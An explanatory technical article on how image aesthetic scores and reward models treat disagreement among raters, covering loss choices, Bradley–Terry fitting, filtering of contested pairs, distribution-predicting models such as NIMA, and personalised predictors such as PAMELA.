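Training adjusts a model to make a penalty, called the loss, as small as possible. Suppose the model must give one score, s, to an image that raters scored r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ. The most common penalty is squared error:

loss = (s − r₁)² + (s − r₂)² + … + (s − rₙ)²

The slope of this curve is 2 × (n × s − the sum of the ratings). It is zero when s equals the sum divided by n, which is the mean.

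With absolute error, the penalty is the distance between the score s and each rating. Raising s slightly brings it closer to every rating above it and further from every rating below it, by the same amount. The loss therefore stops falling when equal numbers of ratings lie on either side, so the best score is the median. If the penalty depended only on whether s matched a rating exactly, the best score would be the most common rating. Squared error makes the best score the mean, so a developer who uses it out of habit has also chosen the mean as the ground truth.

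The choice can change which of two images comes out ahead. Here three raters score images A and B from 1 to 10:

| | Image A | Image B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 6 | 5 | A |
| Rater 2 | 6 | 5 | A |
| Rater 3 | 2 | 10 | B |
| Mean | 4.67 | 6.67 | B |
| Median | 6 | 5 | A |
| Number of raters who prefer it | 2 | 1 | A |
| Mean after rescaling each rater | +0.33 | −0.33 | A |

For the last row, we subtract each rater's average from their scores and divide by their spread. The first rater averages 5.5 with a spread of 0.5, so the scores of 6 and 5 become +1 and −1. The third averages 6 with a spread of 4, so 2 and 10 become −1 and +1. The third rater's eight-point gap now counts the same as the others' one-point gaps.

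All of these calculations are correct. If the numbers measure strength of feeling, the third rater cares far more than the other two and B has a good claim to win, but if the third rater just likes using the ends of the scale, A has the better claim. Subtracting the averages alone would have left B two points ahead, so the reversal comes from dividing by the spread. With two images, that division keeps only each rater's order, while with more images it also keeps how strong a preference is relative to the same rater's other preferences. If a screening rule had removed the third rater as an outlier, A would have won by every method.

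When ratings are spread evenly around their centre, the mean and median are the same, so choosing between them matters less. The ratings of many AVA photographs are spread roughly this way. *Correct for Whom?*, by Goree, Khoo and Crandall, describes how the dataset's creators took the bell-shaped votes as a sign that the mean is a good estimate of a photograph's overall quality. But a bell shape doesn't show that the spread around the mean is error. People's liking for abstract art also seems to follow a bell curve, and it is among the most stable preferences researchers have measured.

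### Fitting one score to people's choices

When raters choose between images, there are no numbers to average, and most developers fit scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that three people compare A with B and two of them choose A. If A wins with probability p, the chance of getting two votes for A and one for B is proportional to p² × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 2/3. The gap between the two scores then follows from the formula:

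2/3 = 1 / (1 + e^−gap)

e^−gap = 1/2

gap = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

These votes could come from two people who always prefer A and one who always prefers B, or from three people who share a weak preference and each pick A two times out of three. The fitted gap is 0.69 in both cases. Asking everyone again would distinguish them, because people with fixed preferences would always repeat their choices, while people with the weak preference would each repeat theirs only 56% of the time. Preference datasets rarely include these repeated judgments.

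Reward models for images differ less on this point than their published formulas suggest. Ma and colleagues show that the losses in several of them, including ones written as a distance between two probability distributions, all simplify to the same expression:

loss = log(1 + e^(loser's score − winner's score))

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when the people choosing have different tastes, such a fit ranks items by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An item's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another item in the collection. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but that the model doesn't receive, such as who is choosing.

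An example with five people shows what training on one score can do. Three of them rank a portrait first, a harbour second and a car park third. The other two rank the harbour first, the car park second and the portrait last.

| | Against the portrait | Against the harbour | Against the car park | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Harbour | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
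| Car park | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The harbour gets the highest score, although a majority prefers the portrait to both other pictures. At the best fit, each picture's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the picture with the most wins overall scores highest. The harbour's score is about 0.31 above the portrait's, which predicts that the harbour wins 58% of their comparisons, but it actually wins 40%. Without the car park, the portrait would have come first, so the order of two pictures can depend on what else is in the collection.

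The three people who like the portrait could also have put it first by pretending to prefer the car park to the harbour. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count gives voters this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences. Paid raters have little reason to do so, but people who care which company tops a leaderboard might do it.

The proof assumes that all pairs are equally likely to be compared, that the number of choices is unlimited and that the model can give any item any score. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly. Raters usually compare images made from the same prompt, and a neural network gives similar scores to similar pictures. The Borda count therefore describes how reward models tend to score items, but it may not predict a particular model's scores.

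Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that pooled choices rank items in the same order as the average of everyone's ratings if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every item. That condition fails when some images divide people and others don't, as with the two AVA photographs that both average 5.92.

In their simulation, the items with the highest average value scored below some less valued items because people disagreed about them. Each item had a position between 0 and 1. Up to 0.8, everyone valued an item at its position. Above 0.8, an item was worth either twice its position or nothing, with equal probability, so the average value kept rising smoothly. But the fitted scores followed the Borda count, which by a rough calculation falls from about 0.9 to about 0.45 at 0.8.

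In general, no method can recover the order of the mean scores from choices alone, however many there are, because choices don't show how strongly each rater prefers one option. If the third rater in the earlier table had scored A and B at 5 and 6 instead of 2 and 10, every choice would have been the same, but A would have had the higher mean (5.67 against 5.33). Whether this is a defect depends on the case. Leaving out strength of preference stops a few people with extreme feelings from deciding the result, but it also gives little weight to a minority with a great deal at stake.

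### Leaving out contested pairs

Developers can also remove disagreement from the data before training a model. Kong and colleagues did a mild version of this with AADB. When they chose pairs of photographs for training, they could favour pairs whose average scores differed widely, because most raters would probably agree on which photograph was better.

Ma and colleagues went further. Between 9 and 19 raters judged each pair, with instructions to weigh artistry, detail and overall appeal as well as the match with the prompt. They report a 90% agreement threshold for the dataset, and also that pairs needed a "confidence" above 95% to be used in training the model. Confidence is not simply the share of votes, since one published example had a confidence of 0.98 when eight of nine raters (89%) agreed. The number of dissenting votes a pair could have is therefore unclear, but a pair that split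 two to one would presumably have been excluded.

The threshold applied to only 652,000 of the about 1.5 million pairs the model learned from. Another 250,000 came from an older dataset, where Ma and colleagues picked pairs with the help of a filtering model they had trained on hand-chosen examples. Two other public datasets supplied 470,000. The last 150,000 record choices that users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, made for themselves, and those choices served directly as labels.

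Keeping only the winner of each pair also changes what the scores mean. If 18 out of 19 people choose one image, fitting their individual votes gives a score gap of ln 18, or about 2.9. If the dataset records only that this image won, nothing in that pair's data limits the gap, and training keeps widening it. The model's output then no longer represents the share of viewers who would prefer the image. The model also scores contested pairs, although it learned mostly from pairs where people agreed.

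To soften this, HPSv3 gives each image a range of plausible scores, defined by a centre and a width, which lets the model represent uncertainty about a pair. This raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 76.9% on its own test pairs and from 70.6% to 72.8% on test pairs from Pick-a-Pic, another preference dataset. Ma and colleagues present the range as protection against inconsistent or mistaken labels, so they still treat disagreement as a fault in the data.

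They also report that raters agreed more than in the previous version of the dataset, with average convergence rising from 59.9% to 76.5%, and take this as a sign of better annotation. Some of the rise may come from the pictures, because the new dataset added high-quality photographs and images from much better generators. People easily agree that a good photograph is better than the output of an early image generator. As Hönekopp showed with faces, a wider range of quality raises agreement even if nobody's taste changes.

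Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that HPSv3's entry test and confidence threshold discard disagreement by design, which is where unconventional preferences would appear. They accept that an average preference exists as a statistic, but say that a model trained on it serves "an imaginary, abstract person". Their objection is strong for pairs where people disagreed because they wanted different things. On other pairs, people must have disagreed because the two images were about equally good, and discarding those loses very little. Without repeated choices from the same people, nobody can tell how many of the discarded pairs were of each kind.

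The reward model that Arena's researchers published in October 2026 uses no agreement threshold. Ban and colleagues trained it on about 5 million votes, cast from April 2025 to June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. They first removed careless voters and low-quality prompts. They also made small random changes to each image's brightness, contrast and colour so that the score wouldn't depend on them.

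Each training example is a single vote, so people's disagreements stay in the data. But the model's input doesn't include who voted, and the model gives each image only one score. When two visitors want opposite things from similar pictures, their votes push the difference between the pictures' scores in opposite directions and partly cancel.

More votes made the reward model more useful. Ban and colleagues tuned an image generator with versions of the reward model trained on different numbers of votes, then had another AI model compare the results with the untuned generator's images. The tuned generator won 54% of the comparisons when the reward model was trained on 10,000 votes, 61% with either 100,000 or 500,000, and 64% with the full set. More votes give a more precise estimate of what Arena's visitors prefer as a group, but one score can't distinguish between visitors with different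 tastes, however many votes it is based on.

### Asking a second group about the same photographs

If a mean score serves as ground truth, a second group of people should arrive at roughly the same one. About 4,100 photographs have both contest votes in AVA and ratings from a separate online survey in EVA. Bartho and colleagues found that the two sets of averages correlate at only 0.49. If both sets follow bell curves, they put about two-thirds of the pairs of photographs in the same order and reverse the rest.

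Chance can't explain much of the gap. AVA has about 210 votes per photograph and EVA has 30 to 40. Even if any two people's ratings correlated at only 0.1, the averages of groups this large should correlate at about 0.87, as long as both groups were answering the same question and shared the same general taste. So either the groups differ in taste or they were judging different things.

Bartho and colleagues suspect the second, since AVA's voters judged entries in themed contests and EVA's raters judged aesthetic quality on an explicit scale. The narrow range of AVA's scores also lowers the correlation, because a change in the question or the audience can easily outweigh small differences in quality. EVA's rule of including only photographs with AVA scores between 4 and 9 has less effect. It probably removed few pictures, since most of AVA lies between 4.5 and 6.5.

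The figure for AADB is lower. Kong and colleagues had groups of five online workers rate batches of ten photographs. The agreement within groups was statistically significant for 98.45% of batches, and the researchers concluded that the ratings were reliable enough for research. Significance means only that the workers agreed more than people answering independently would, and even a small shared taste can produce that much agreement.

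Goree and colleagues later asked 165 people in the United States to compare pairs of the same photographs and used their choices to score each photograph. These scores had a correlation of 0.27 with the original averages. The researchers contrast this with a leading model's rank correlation of 0.879, reported in earlier work. A model can evidently learn to reproduce one group's scores very well even when another group would score the photographs differently.

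But 0.27 probably understates how good the original scores are. Each photograph had five ratings in AADB and appeared in about three of the new comparisons, so both sets of scores contain a lot of error. The question also differed, since Kong's workers rated a photograph's aesthetics and the new participants chose the image they enjoyed more.

Goree and colleagues also tested how well the original scores predicted each participant's answers, which could be a preference for one image, for the other, or for neither. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 58%, and for 12 people it was worse than guessing. They conclude that the AADB average represents some people's taste much better than others'. That may be right, but the range is weak evidence for it because each figure is based on about 80 pairs. If the true accuracy had been 43% for everyone, chance alone would have spread 165 people over roughly the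 same range. The work on taste typicality is better evidence, because it found more variation in how closely people followed the average than chance would produce.

### When an average is good enough

Averaging remains the standard method partly because it removes error so easily. In XPASS-Vis, shared taste accounts for only about 24% of the variance in individual ratings of artworks, while error and private taste account for the other 76%. Averaging 25 ratings of each artwork shrinks those 76 points to about 3 and leaves the 24 points of shared taste unchanged. Shared taste then accounts for nearly 90% of the variance in the averages.

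An average also requires no information about the viewer. A developer can train on AVA, which doesn't identify its voters, and the model can score an image for somebody who has never rated anything. Doing better takes many ratings from each person. For the artworks in XPASS-Vis, a personal model given 100 of a person's own ratings barely improved on the average of other people's ratings.

Other people's opinions can improve a person's predictions about their own enjoyment. *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste*, by Johannes Müller-Trede and three co-authors, proposes that the gain depends on how varied the crowd is, how similar its preferences are to the person's own and how well people can tell what they will like. The paper tests this theory in two laboratory studies, one with music and one with short films. According to a summary by IESE, Müller-Trede's business school, averaged opinions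 helped to predict how much an individual would enjoy something, as they help with questions of fact. People with little experience of a field have particular reason to follow the average, because they must rate many of the same things as others to find out whose taste resembles their own.

These advantages are greatest when people differ in how strongly they feel but not in what they prefer. Judgments of faces come closer to this than judgments of artworks, because few people's overall preferences run against the group's. But private taste still made up about half of the stable variation in Hönekopp's face ratings, so a single ranking of faces would often put two of them in the wrong order for a particular person. An average is also reasonable when one picture has to serve a large audience, as when a museum chooses a poster, because no choice could satisfy everyone. But the raters must resemble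 that audience and must have answered the museum's question. Contest votes on "Skyscape", for example, would be a doubtful guide to a poster even if every voter had agreed.

Average ratings work badly for images that divide people and for viewers whose preferences are the opposite of the majority's. Adding more raters doesn't help in either case.

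## Training on the spread of ratings

A model can preserve disagreement among raters by learning the whole distribution of ratings instead of the average. AVA has ten possible scores, so this requires a loss that compares the predicted shares of ratings across the ten scores with the actual shares.

### The earth mover's distance

Suppose image X gets half 5s and half 6s, while image Y gets half 2s and half 9s. Both average 5.5. Every rating of X is half a point from the average, so the variance is 0.5², or 0.25. Every rating of Y is 3.5 points away, so the variance is 3.5², or 12.25.

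The earth mover's distance treats each distribution as piles of earth and asks how much work it takes to turn one into the other. To turn X into Y, we move the 5s down three points and the 6s up three points. Half the votes times three points, plus the other half times three points, makes 3 scale points. A computer gets the same answer by comparing running totals, which give the share of votes at or below each score:

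| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 3. In *NIMA*, Talebi and Milanfar (2017) used this distance to train an aesthetic model at Google. They took networks that already recognised objects and replaced the last layer with ten outputs, one per score. Their version averages the gaps over the ten scores, which gives 0.3 for X and Y. In training they squared the gaps before averaging, because this makes the loss easier to minimise.

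Cross-entropy, the usual loss for sorting images into categories, ignores the order of the scores. Suppose everyone gives a photograph a 6. One model predicts 10% 6s and 90% 5s, and another predicts 10% 6s and 90% 1s. Cross-entropy penalises them equally, but the earth mover's distance is 0.9 points for the first and 4.5 for the second.

Training a model to predict distributions can still involve treating some disagreement as a fault. In *Predicting Aesthetic Score Distribution through Cumulative Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2017) used a different formula to compare running totals and gave photographs more weight in training if their votes looked like a bell curve. Their weighting formula would give a photograph whose votes split evenly between two scores a weight of about 0.29, compared with 1 for a bell curve. They meant the weight to measure reliability, but votes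 can also split because viewers want different things.

### How well models predict disagreement

Models predict the average rating much better than the spread of ratings. For the best version of NIMA, predicted and actual means correlated at 0.636 on AVA, but standard deviations correlated at 0.233. With a newer network, Jang and colleagues got about 0.72 and 0.29 from the same kind of training.

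Chance in the votes explains little of this difference. Gattupalli, Chandakkar and Li (2017), in *A Computational Approach to Relative Aesthetics*, found that the variance of a photograph's votes in AVA averages 2.08 and has a standard deviation of 0.6 across photographs. With 210 votes per photograph, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.2 in that variance. By this rough calculation, a perfect model could reach a correlation of about 0.94. The votes therefore contain plenty of information about which photographs divide people, but models recover little of it from the pixels.

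A predicted spread can also come from the model's uncertainty. Suppose everyone gave one photograph a 4 and another a 9, and the model can't tell the two apart. The squared gaps are smallest if it predicts half 4s and half 9s for both, which looks like disagreement even though the voters agreed completely about each one.

A model can be confident about an image even when people disagree about it. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested eight image classifiers on pictures of objects and facial expressions that several people had labelled. The models' uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at only 0.24 to 0.55. For half of the object pictures, all eight models gave the same answer although people had disagreed. These classifiers learned from one label per image, and the task wasn't aesthetic. The result is mainly a reason to train on disagreement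 directly, since a model's uncertainty doesn't reliably match human disagreement.

Talebi and Milanfar predicted the distribution partly because they found that doing so improved predictions of the mean. Their best version had a rank correlation of 0.612 with the actual means, compared with 0.558 for Kong and colleagues' earlier model. But their smallest network reached only 0.510, so the choice of network could explain the improvement. They also ranked photographs by the predicted mean, and their follow-up on retouching photographs, *Learned Perceptual Image Enhancement* (2017), again reduced the predicted distribution to its mean. Using only the mean makes X and Y equally good.

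### Pleasing, displeasing or uncertain

Jang and colleagues tried to make the spread easier to interpret. They rescale the votes to run from 0 to 1 and fit a beta distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, α and β. The height of the curve at x is proportional to:

x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1)

Raising α moves the curve towards the high scores, raising β moves it towards the low ones, and raising both makes it narrower. Three probabilities then follow:

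pleasing = (α − 1) / (α + β)

displeasing = (β − 1) / (α + β)

uncertain = 2 / (α + β)

If α is 6 and β is 4, these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is 3 and β is 2, they are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Both curves average about 6.4 on AVA's scale, but the second is wider, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, compared with 1.3 for the first. Jang and colleagues prefer the uncertainty figure, which always lies between 0 and 1, to a standard deviation for that reason.

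However, the three numbers are not shares of viewers. On the first curve, about 75% of the votes lie above the middle of the scale, yet the probability of "pleasing" is 0.5. The formulas come from subjective logic, a method of reasoning in which uncertainty means a lack of evidence, but two hundred people can disagree about a photograph without lacking evidence about it.

The method also assumes that the votes have a single peak, so it can't represent Y. Its closest fit is a flat curve, as if people had spread their votes evenly from 1 to 10. Jang and colleagues found a single peak in 94.56% of AVA's photographs and suggest that some of the extra peaks in the rest are noise. But opposing groups can still produce a single peak, as happens with two equally large groups centred on 4.5 and 6.5, each with a standard deviation of 1.3. Murray and colleagues had also tried beta curves on AVA and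 found that they fitted poorly.

Even so, the curves helped with prediction. When a network learned α and β along with the ten shares, the correlation between its predictions and actual uncertainty rose from 0.275 to 0.333. Jang and colleagues also simulated a service that recommends photographs. When it recommended every photograph with a predicted mean above 5, an average of 58.26% of voters had scored each one above 5. When it recommended only those classed as pleasing, the figure was 61.79%. They didn't test whether a stricter cutoff for the mean would have done as well.

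### Which photographs divide people

Murray and colleagues compared AVA photographs with similar average ratings and noticed that those with more scattered votes tended to be unconventional, either edgy or open to interpretation. One entry to a challenge called "Faceless" averaged 5.46 with a variance of 5.27, and the comments suggest that many voters found it funny while others may have found it rude.

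This finding rests on looking at examples, not on a measure of how conventional each photograph was. Some of the spread also comes from the contest. Eleven of the twenty challenges with the least disagreement were "free studies", in which members could photograph anything. Murray and colleagues conclude that set themes increase disagreement, probably because voters differ on how well an entry fits the theme.

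Schifanella, Redi and Aiello (2015), in *An Image is Worth More than a Thousand Favorites*, had online workers rate 10,800 Flickr photographs from 1 to 5, with at least five ratings for each. The more Flickr users had marked a photograph as a favourite, the more its ratings varied, except for pictures of people. The researchers suggest that viewers agree about flaws such as bad focus but not about what makes a picture exceptional.

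Their instructions may have contributed, because they defined the low grades by technical faults and the high grades partly by "artistic value". The published spread also seems to cover all the ratings in each popularity band. If so, it includes differences between pictures as well as disagreement about each one.

Comparing spreads is difficult near the ends of a scale. The largest possible variance is:

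(mean − lowest score) × (highest score − mean)

On a scale from 1 to 10, the largest possible variance is 20.25 for a mean of 5.5 but only 4.25 for a mean of 9.5. A small variance near the top of the scale can therefore reflect this limit more than agreement among raters. AVA's photographs rarely come near the limit, and their variance tends to grow as the mean moves away from the middle. In LIVE, a set of phone photographs that Talebi and Milanfar also used, the spread is largest near the average. A developer who wants to find divisive pictures should compare pictures with similar means.

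A distribution also describes only the people who voted. Schifanella and colleagues trained one model on their Flickr ratings and another on AVA, using the same visual measurements. For little-known Flickr pictures of animals, the first model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the workers' ratings, and the second's had 0.25. For city scenes, the figures were 0.46 and 0.12. The two datasets differed in their photographs and the question asked as well as in their raters, so the gap isn't due to taste alone. But a model trained on AVA's distributions predicts the spread of ratings among DPChallenge's members, which may be a poor guide to how other people would rate the same photographs. And since each member voted once per photograph, the predicted spread includes rating error as well as differences in taste.

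### Reward models that predict a variance

Most reward models learn from choices between pairs, so they have no rating distribution to copy, but some still predict a mean and a variance for each image. HPSv3 does this, and Ma and colleagues, who built it, see the variance as a way to handle inconsistent annotation. Two models for judging edited images, *EditReward* (2025) and *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), adopted both the method and this rationale. Ban and colleagues' newer Arena model does not predict a variance.

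A common version imagines that each image's value follows a bell curve and calculates:

probability that A beats B = Φ((mean A − mean B) / √(variance A + variance B))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given number. If A's mean is higher by 1 and the variances add up to 1, A wins 84% of the time. If the variances add up to 4, A wins 69% of the time. A lopsided vote can therefore come from a large gap between the means or a small total variance, but we can't tell which from the vote alone, since a gap of 2 with a total variance of 4 also gives 84%.

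In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026), which predicts a variance for images still being generated, notes that a single pair determines only the sum of the two variances. When the means are equal, as for X and Y, the formula gives 50% whatever the variances are.

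Fang and colleagues solve the problem with two fixed thresholds. Suppose they are 4 and 7, and an item has an 84% chance of exceeding 4 and a 16% chance of exceeding 7. The thresholds are then one standard deviation below and above the mean, so the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. If the probabilities are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 5.5 but the standard deviation is 3.

They tested this on text answers from language models. After training on one set of preferences, a reward model without the thresholds chose the better answer in 73.2% of a benchmark's pairs, while models with thresholds chose it in 78.4% to 82.1%. But other AI models supplied the threshold labels, so some of the gain may come from those models' judgment. For images, ordinary ratings would supply the labels, because they already show how many people rated a picture above any score.

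### Predicting the share of votes

Another approach is to predict how many people would choose each option. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models that judge other models' answers to state the probability that a person would prefer answer B. For each vote, the judge received this reward:

reward = 1 − (stated probability − vote)²

A vote for B counts as 1 and a vote for A counts as 0. If 70% of people prefer B, a judge that always predicts 100% for B earns 0.70 on average, while one that predicts 70% earns 0.79. No other prediction earns more than 0.79, so the judge can learn the true share even if each training pair has only one vote.

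With one vote on each of 50,000 pairs, this training gave a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.126 when the researchers asked the untrained model for its confidence. They used only text, and the votes came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas. They did not test whether such a judge could predict how real people divide over pictures.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small group of weighted models. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, models with 70% of the total weight should rank that answer higher. Each model can then represent a consistent point of view, which Bradley–Terry scores cannot do because they don't distinguish opposing camps. The experiments also used text.

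However, the group may not match any real camps. Suppose that half of viewers prefer abstract paintings to figurative ones, and half prefer muted colours to bright ones. The percentages would be the same whether these were the same people or different people. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of tastes fit the same percentages, so nobody can recover the real mixture without knowing who cast which votes.

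### Choosing one image

An image generator still has to produce a particular picture. A developer could subtract one standard deviation from each mean, which scores X at 5 and Y at 2, or add it, which scores X at 6 and Y at 9. Subtracting favours pictures that please most people a little, while adding favours pictures that please some people a lot. Fang and colleagues found that penalising variance selected better answers, but they judged quality by a single score from another reward model. If Murray and colleagues' observation holds more widely, the same penalty would probably favour conventional pictures.

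Halpern and colleagues describe three other options. A system can show several outputs or blend them, choose one to suit a preference the user has stated, or pick a point of view at random in proportion to its support. They recommend the random choice for creative work, including image generation. Choosing at random gives minority tastes a share of the pictures, but a user may get one that suits someone else's taste.

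Showing a user several pictures changes which ones are worth making. If a user sees four pictures like X, the best is at most a 6. Four pictures like Y give that user a 94% chance of at least one 9, if users' ratings of the four are independent. If instead the same half of users love all four, each picture's rating distribution is unchanged, but the chance falls to 50%, and the other half get four 2s.

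## Predicting what one person will like

A model trained to predict the distribution of ratings can estimate that half of viewers will love a picture, but not which ones. Personalised prediction tries to predict how much a particular person will like it, which requires some of that person's own ratings. Researchers usually give a model only 10 or 100 of these ratings, so most methods start with what people in general like and use the individual's ratings to adjust the prediction.

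### Adding a correction to a general score

The 2017 paper that introduced FLICKR-AES set the pattern. The dataset contains 40,000 photographs from Flickr, each with five ratings, and it links every rating to one of 210 raters. As Goree and colleagues describe the method, a neural network first learned to predict a general score from everyone's ratings. A simpler model then learned how far one person's ratings departed from that score:

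predicted rating = general score + personal correction

Suppose the general score for the foggy harbour is 6, and a rater has scored other misty photographs about 1.5 points above their general scores. The correction for the harbour is then about +1.5, and the predicted score is about 7.5. The model estimated the correction from the photograph's content and from attributes such as colour harmony and depth of field.

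The correction improved little with extra ratings. *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for this method and its successors on the same 37 test raters. Each score is the rank correlation between predictions and ratings, calculated for each person and then averaged. The 2017 method reached 0.513 with ten ratings per person and 0.524 with a hundred. Later methods, given a hundred ratings, reached 0.639 in 2020 and 0.748 in 2024, and Yang and colleagues' model reached 0.778.

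Meanwhile, researchers had started to collect more information about raters. PARA (2022) records each rater's age, gender, education, personality and experience with art and photography. Each rater scored between 140 and 3,500 photographs. LAPIS (2025) records similar information about people who rated artworks. Several methods use these profiles as well as the ratings.

The newest methods start from image-and-language models, which take in pictures and text together. Yang and colleagues first train one to predict how people's ratings of a picture divide among five words, from "excellent" to "poor". They then ask a new person to rate some pictures, favouring those for which the model predicts widely spread ratings and those for which its prediction changes when the prompt describes the person's age, personality and experience. They train a small add-on to the model on the person's ratings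 and compare it with the add-ons of people in the training data. To make the final prediction, they use a weighted blend of the add-ons of six people who seem to share the new person's taste.

Much of the progress since 2017 comes from starting with a better general model. When Yang and colleagues tuned theirs on ten randomly chosen ratings, without the choosing or the blending, the correlation was 0.644, which is 0.131 above the 2017 method. Adding both steps raised it by another 0.048. They helped more with a hundred ratings, raising the correlation from 0.672 to 0.778.

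Choosing the most divisive photographs for training raised the correlation from 0.672 to 0.717 before any blending, but part of that rise may come from an easier test. Each FLICKR-AES test rater scored between 105 and 171 photographs, so using 100 for training leaves between 5 and 71. If researchers test on those, as is usual, the test contains only the least divisive photographs.

### A vector for each person

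A model can also learn a description of each person during training. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) does this with a dataset and model called PAMELA (written PAM∃LA). Earlier datasets with many ratings per image consisted of photographs or artworks by people, while PAMELA's 5,077 images come from two image generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. About 2,000 resemble artworks, and the rest resemble photographs of subjects including fashion, food, architecture and film scenes.

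About 200 people gave roughly 70,000 ratings, about 15 per image, and a typical rater scored 365 images. Raters used a slider from "bad" to "excellent", following instructions to consider how beautiful an image was, how much they liked and preferred it, and how drawn they were to it. A single rating therefore covers several judgments that can differ for the same image.

The model receives the image, the prompt that produced it, a description of the image's content and style, the rater's demographic details, and a vector (a list of numbers) for the rater. Each rater's vector starts without any meaning, and training adjusts it along with the rest of the model to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Two people can therefore end up with similar vectors if they like the same things for reasons that their age and gender don't reveal. Maerten and colleagues trained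 the model on PARA and LAPIS as well as on their own images.

A new user has no vector, so the model borrows one. An existing network turns each image into a list of numbers that describes it, and the new user rates 15 images. Their profile is the average of those lists, with higher-rated images counting for more:

profile = (rating₁ × image₁ + rating₂ × image₂ + …) / (rating₁ + rating₂ + …)

The model compares this profile with the profiles of everyone in the training data, finds the five most similar people and averages their learned vectors, giving more weight to people who are more similar. On the similarity scale that Maerten and colleagues use, 1 means that two profiles point in the same direction, and someone at 0.9 gets about 2.7 times as much weight as someone at 0.8.

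The profile is a crude summary of taste. A disliked image still moves the profile toward itself, only less than a liked one does. Someone who scores every image 4 gets the same profile as someone who scores the same images 2. With only 15 images, the profile also depends a good deal on which ones the person happened to see.

### How well PAMELA predicts

Maerten and colleagues tested the model on 27 people whose ratings it had not seen in training. Given two images rated by the same person, the model gave the higher score to the one that person had rated higher in 66.3% of pairs. HPSv3, the strongest of the general models they compared, did so in 64.3% of pairs, and the LAION predictor in 51.1%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

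PAMELA used these rival models without retraining them. Its own model had trained on about 50,000 ratings of images from the same two generators, and the raters had used the same slider and instructions. HPSv3 had learned from other images and from comparisons in which raters also weighed how well a picture matched its prompt. The two-point lead therefore combines the benefits of personalization and of training on data that closely matched the test.

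An experiment in the paper's appendix helps to separate them. Maerten and colleagues trained a version of the model without personal vectors and compared the two versions on PAMELA, PARA and LAPIS together. The figures are the percentages of pairs in the right order:

| | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| With personal vectors | 73.1% | 70.6% |
| Without personal vectors | 71.2% | 71.9% |

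The vectors improved predictions for people in the training data, who had typically rated hundreds of images. The borrowed vectors made predictions slightly worse for new users, so PAMELA's lead over HPSv3 in this group is weak evidence that it had learned their individual taste. Maerten and colleagues kept the borrowed vectors because they wanted performance to fall as little as possible between known and new users.

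Accuracy also depended on how many ratings the new user gave. It was 63.7% to 64.1% with five ratings, slightly below HPSv3, then peaked at 66.3% with 15 and fell to about 65% with 20 or 25. More information about a person shouldn't make predictions worse, so part of the peak is probably luck. Maerten and colleagues report results for eleven combinations of settings on these test users, and 66.3% is the best of them.

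Accuracy rose to nearly 80% without the pairs that a person had scored almost equally. Those pairs contain a lot of rating error, because someone who gives two images 61 and 63 on a fine-grained slider could easily reverse their order the next day. The study doesn't report test–retest reliability, so it isn't clear how close 66.3% is to the best possible result.

The harder test uses pairs of images where one user preferred the first and another preferred the second. A model that gives each image a single score must be wrong about one of the two users. PAMELA's model predicted 61.4% of these preferences correctly for known users and 55.2% for new users.

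If people prefer each image in a pair equally often, a general model gets exactly 50%. But if ten people prefer one image and five prefer the other, a general model that picks the majority's choice predicts two-thirds of their preferences correctly. Maerten and colleagues give 50% as the chance level but don't report HPSv3's accuracy on these pairs, which would have shown whether the comparison was balanced. The 61.4% for known users is probably too high to come from predicting the majority's choice alone, since the same users' vectors also helped in the other experiment. The 55.2% for new users is harder to interpret.

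### Harsh and lenient raters

Some published results make personalisation look better than it is, because they pool all the raters' scores before calculating a correlation. Suppose that a harsh rater gives three pictures 1, 2 and 3, and a lenient rater gives the same pictures 3, 4 and 5. A model that never looks at the pictures predicts 2 every time for the harsh rater and 4 every time for the lenient one:

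| | Harsh rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Actual ratings | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Predictions | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 |

Predictions and ratings correlate at 0.77 across all six ratings, but the model couldn't predict which picture either rater would like best. The correlation is high because the difference between the two raters' averages accounts for 60% of the variance in the ratings, and the square root of 0.6 is 0.77.

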